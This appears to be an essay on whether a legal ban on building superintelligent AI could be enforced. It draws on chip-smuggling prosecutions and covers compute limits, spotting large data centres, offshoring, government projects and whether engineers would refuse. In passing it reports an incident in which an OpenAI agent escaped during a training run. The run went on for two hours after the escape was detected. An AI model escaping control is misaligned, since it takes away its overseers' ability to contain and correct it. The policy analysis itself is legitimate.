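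An exporter can look up whether a chip exceeds the legal performance limit, and an AI executive could check a limit on computing power just as easily. A ban on capabilities would be harder to obey, as the Medicare case shows. OpenAI took almost two months to discover what one of its own agents had done.

The largest AI projects are hard to hide because they need huge buildings and a great deal of electricity, but officials have to notice the signs. In the Super Micro case, the company that bought the servers would have needed about 100 megawatts of data centre space in Thailand, a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres running. Officials now say this should have been a warning sign, but servers worth about $2.5 billion had allegedly already gone to China.

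Looking for giant data centres would catch the leading companies but could easily miss smaller projects that still break the American bill's limit of 10^25 operations. CNAS described one smuggler's order for 2,400 H100 chips, worth $120 million. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40% of that in training. Together, the 2,400 chips would perform about 10^18 operations a second and reach the limit in roughly 120 days.

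Once inspectors found a data centre, they would depend heavily on the company's own monitoring and response, which can be slow. In the 20 September episode, OpenAI's system detected within minutes that an agent had escaped, according to California's complaint, but the training run continued for another two hours before anyone stopped it. An inspector who received only weekly reports would have learned of the escape far too late to intervene.

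Investigators should find it easier to attribute a forbidden training run to a person than to attribute a break-in by a runaway agent. Someone has to approve a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars, book the chips and choose the data, and each of these decisions leaves records. Prosecutors in the chip smuggling cases have used false shipping documents as evidence of who was responsible. A company could try to spread the decision across several committees, but the chief executive of a small AI company would struggle to claim she didn't know about its largest expense.

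Officials from both American parties have taken action against OpenAI, so AI companies can face legal consequences. But a federal ban would need willing federal prosecutors, because no one else could enforce it, and a president who wanted a banned project to continue could pardon anyone they had convicted. The president couldn't pardon people convicted under state law, so a criminal ban in California would give executives there more to fear.

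Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a company to shut down a dangerous AI system and fine it up to $20 million a day for refusing. That is up to $7.3 billion a year, enough to matter even to a leading AI company, though its investors would bear most of it. Chip smugglers risked prison for a few million dollars, so some executives would probably risk it for control of the most valuable technology in the world. But many others already have more money than they could spend and would have a lot to lose.

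An American executive planning a very large training run in the United States today would have reason to fear discovery and little hope of hiding her role. Her best chance of avoiding punishment would be a friendly president or an argument about what the law meant.

### Moving the project abroad

Chip smugglers succeed largely by exploiting differences between countries' rules. Lui allegedly sent his servers through Malaysia and Singapore, where he could ship them without a licence, and dealers in China can openly sell smuggled chips because Chinese law doesn't forbid it. Current American rules also generally allow Chinese companies to rent banned chips in foreign data centres, so some don't need to smuggle.

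Other governments sometimes help. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to China, and Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained such chips. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department said it would require licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, with an exception for American-based firms. Smugglers will probably look for another country, but they lose time and money with each change.

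An AI company would be harder to move abroad than a shipment of servers. It would need engineers willing to emigrate, a large supply of electricity and a host government that didn't mind upsetting Washington. Congress could also apply the ban to American citizens abroad, as it has with foreign bribery. These obstacles might stop an established company with thousands of staff, but they would be less likely to stop a small team with rich backers, especially if a foreign government invited it.

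### Projects run by governments

Criminal law can do little when a government wants the forbidden system for itself, as with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Prosecutors say the Chinese government was among the buyers of Lui's servers. They could arrest Lui because he was in California, but they can't arrest the officials who may have placed the orders.

The United States could exempt its own projects too. A company working under a secret military contract would probably have written permission, and its executives would have much less to fear than those at competitors without such a contract. Such an exemption might even encourage companies to seek government contracts.

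### When smaller computers are enough

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. If that continued, a system that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 4,400 in three years. A project authorities could once have spotted from its electricity use might then fit in an ordinary commercial data centre.

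The number of possible offenders would grow at the same time. Prosecutors could watch five companies closely, but not five thousand, and groups with no lawful business to lose would not be restrained by that fear. A ban based on large data centres is therefore likely to work best in its first few years. Lawmakers could lower the limit on computing power as methods improved, but the lower limit would soon restrict ordinary research too.

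Nobody knows whether ASI will need more or less computing power than today's models. The leading companies keep building larger data centres, which suggests they think more computing power still helps. If they are right, the first project to build ASI may be one of the easiest to detect.

### Whether engineers would refuse

A ban would be much easier to enforce if engineers refused to break it. Some AI staff have endorsed the American bill, but there seems to be no public survey of whether they and their colleagues would turn down work that had become a crime.

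Project Maven, Google's contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, is a partial precedent. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. The work was legal, so these employees acted on conscience, and a criminal label might have led more people to join them. But another company could take over the contract, and Google withdrew its promise in 2025.

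Employees can also use their power to support a leader. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he was reinstated, and he returned within days. Many believed in the company's work, and many owned shares whose value depended on it. Staff like these might stand by an executive whom the government accused of reckless development.

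Employees would face a different choice if they could go to prison. The letters at Google and OpenAI exposed nobody to prosecution, and a skilled engineer who left either company could quickly find another job. Under a ban that covered junior staff, as ControlAI's draft does, she could avoid the risk of a criminal record by moving to a lawful project, perhaps for similar pay. Many engineers would probably move, even if they thought the ban was foolish.
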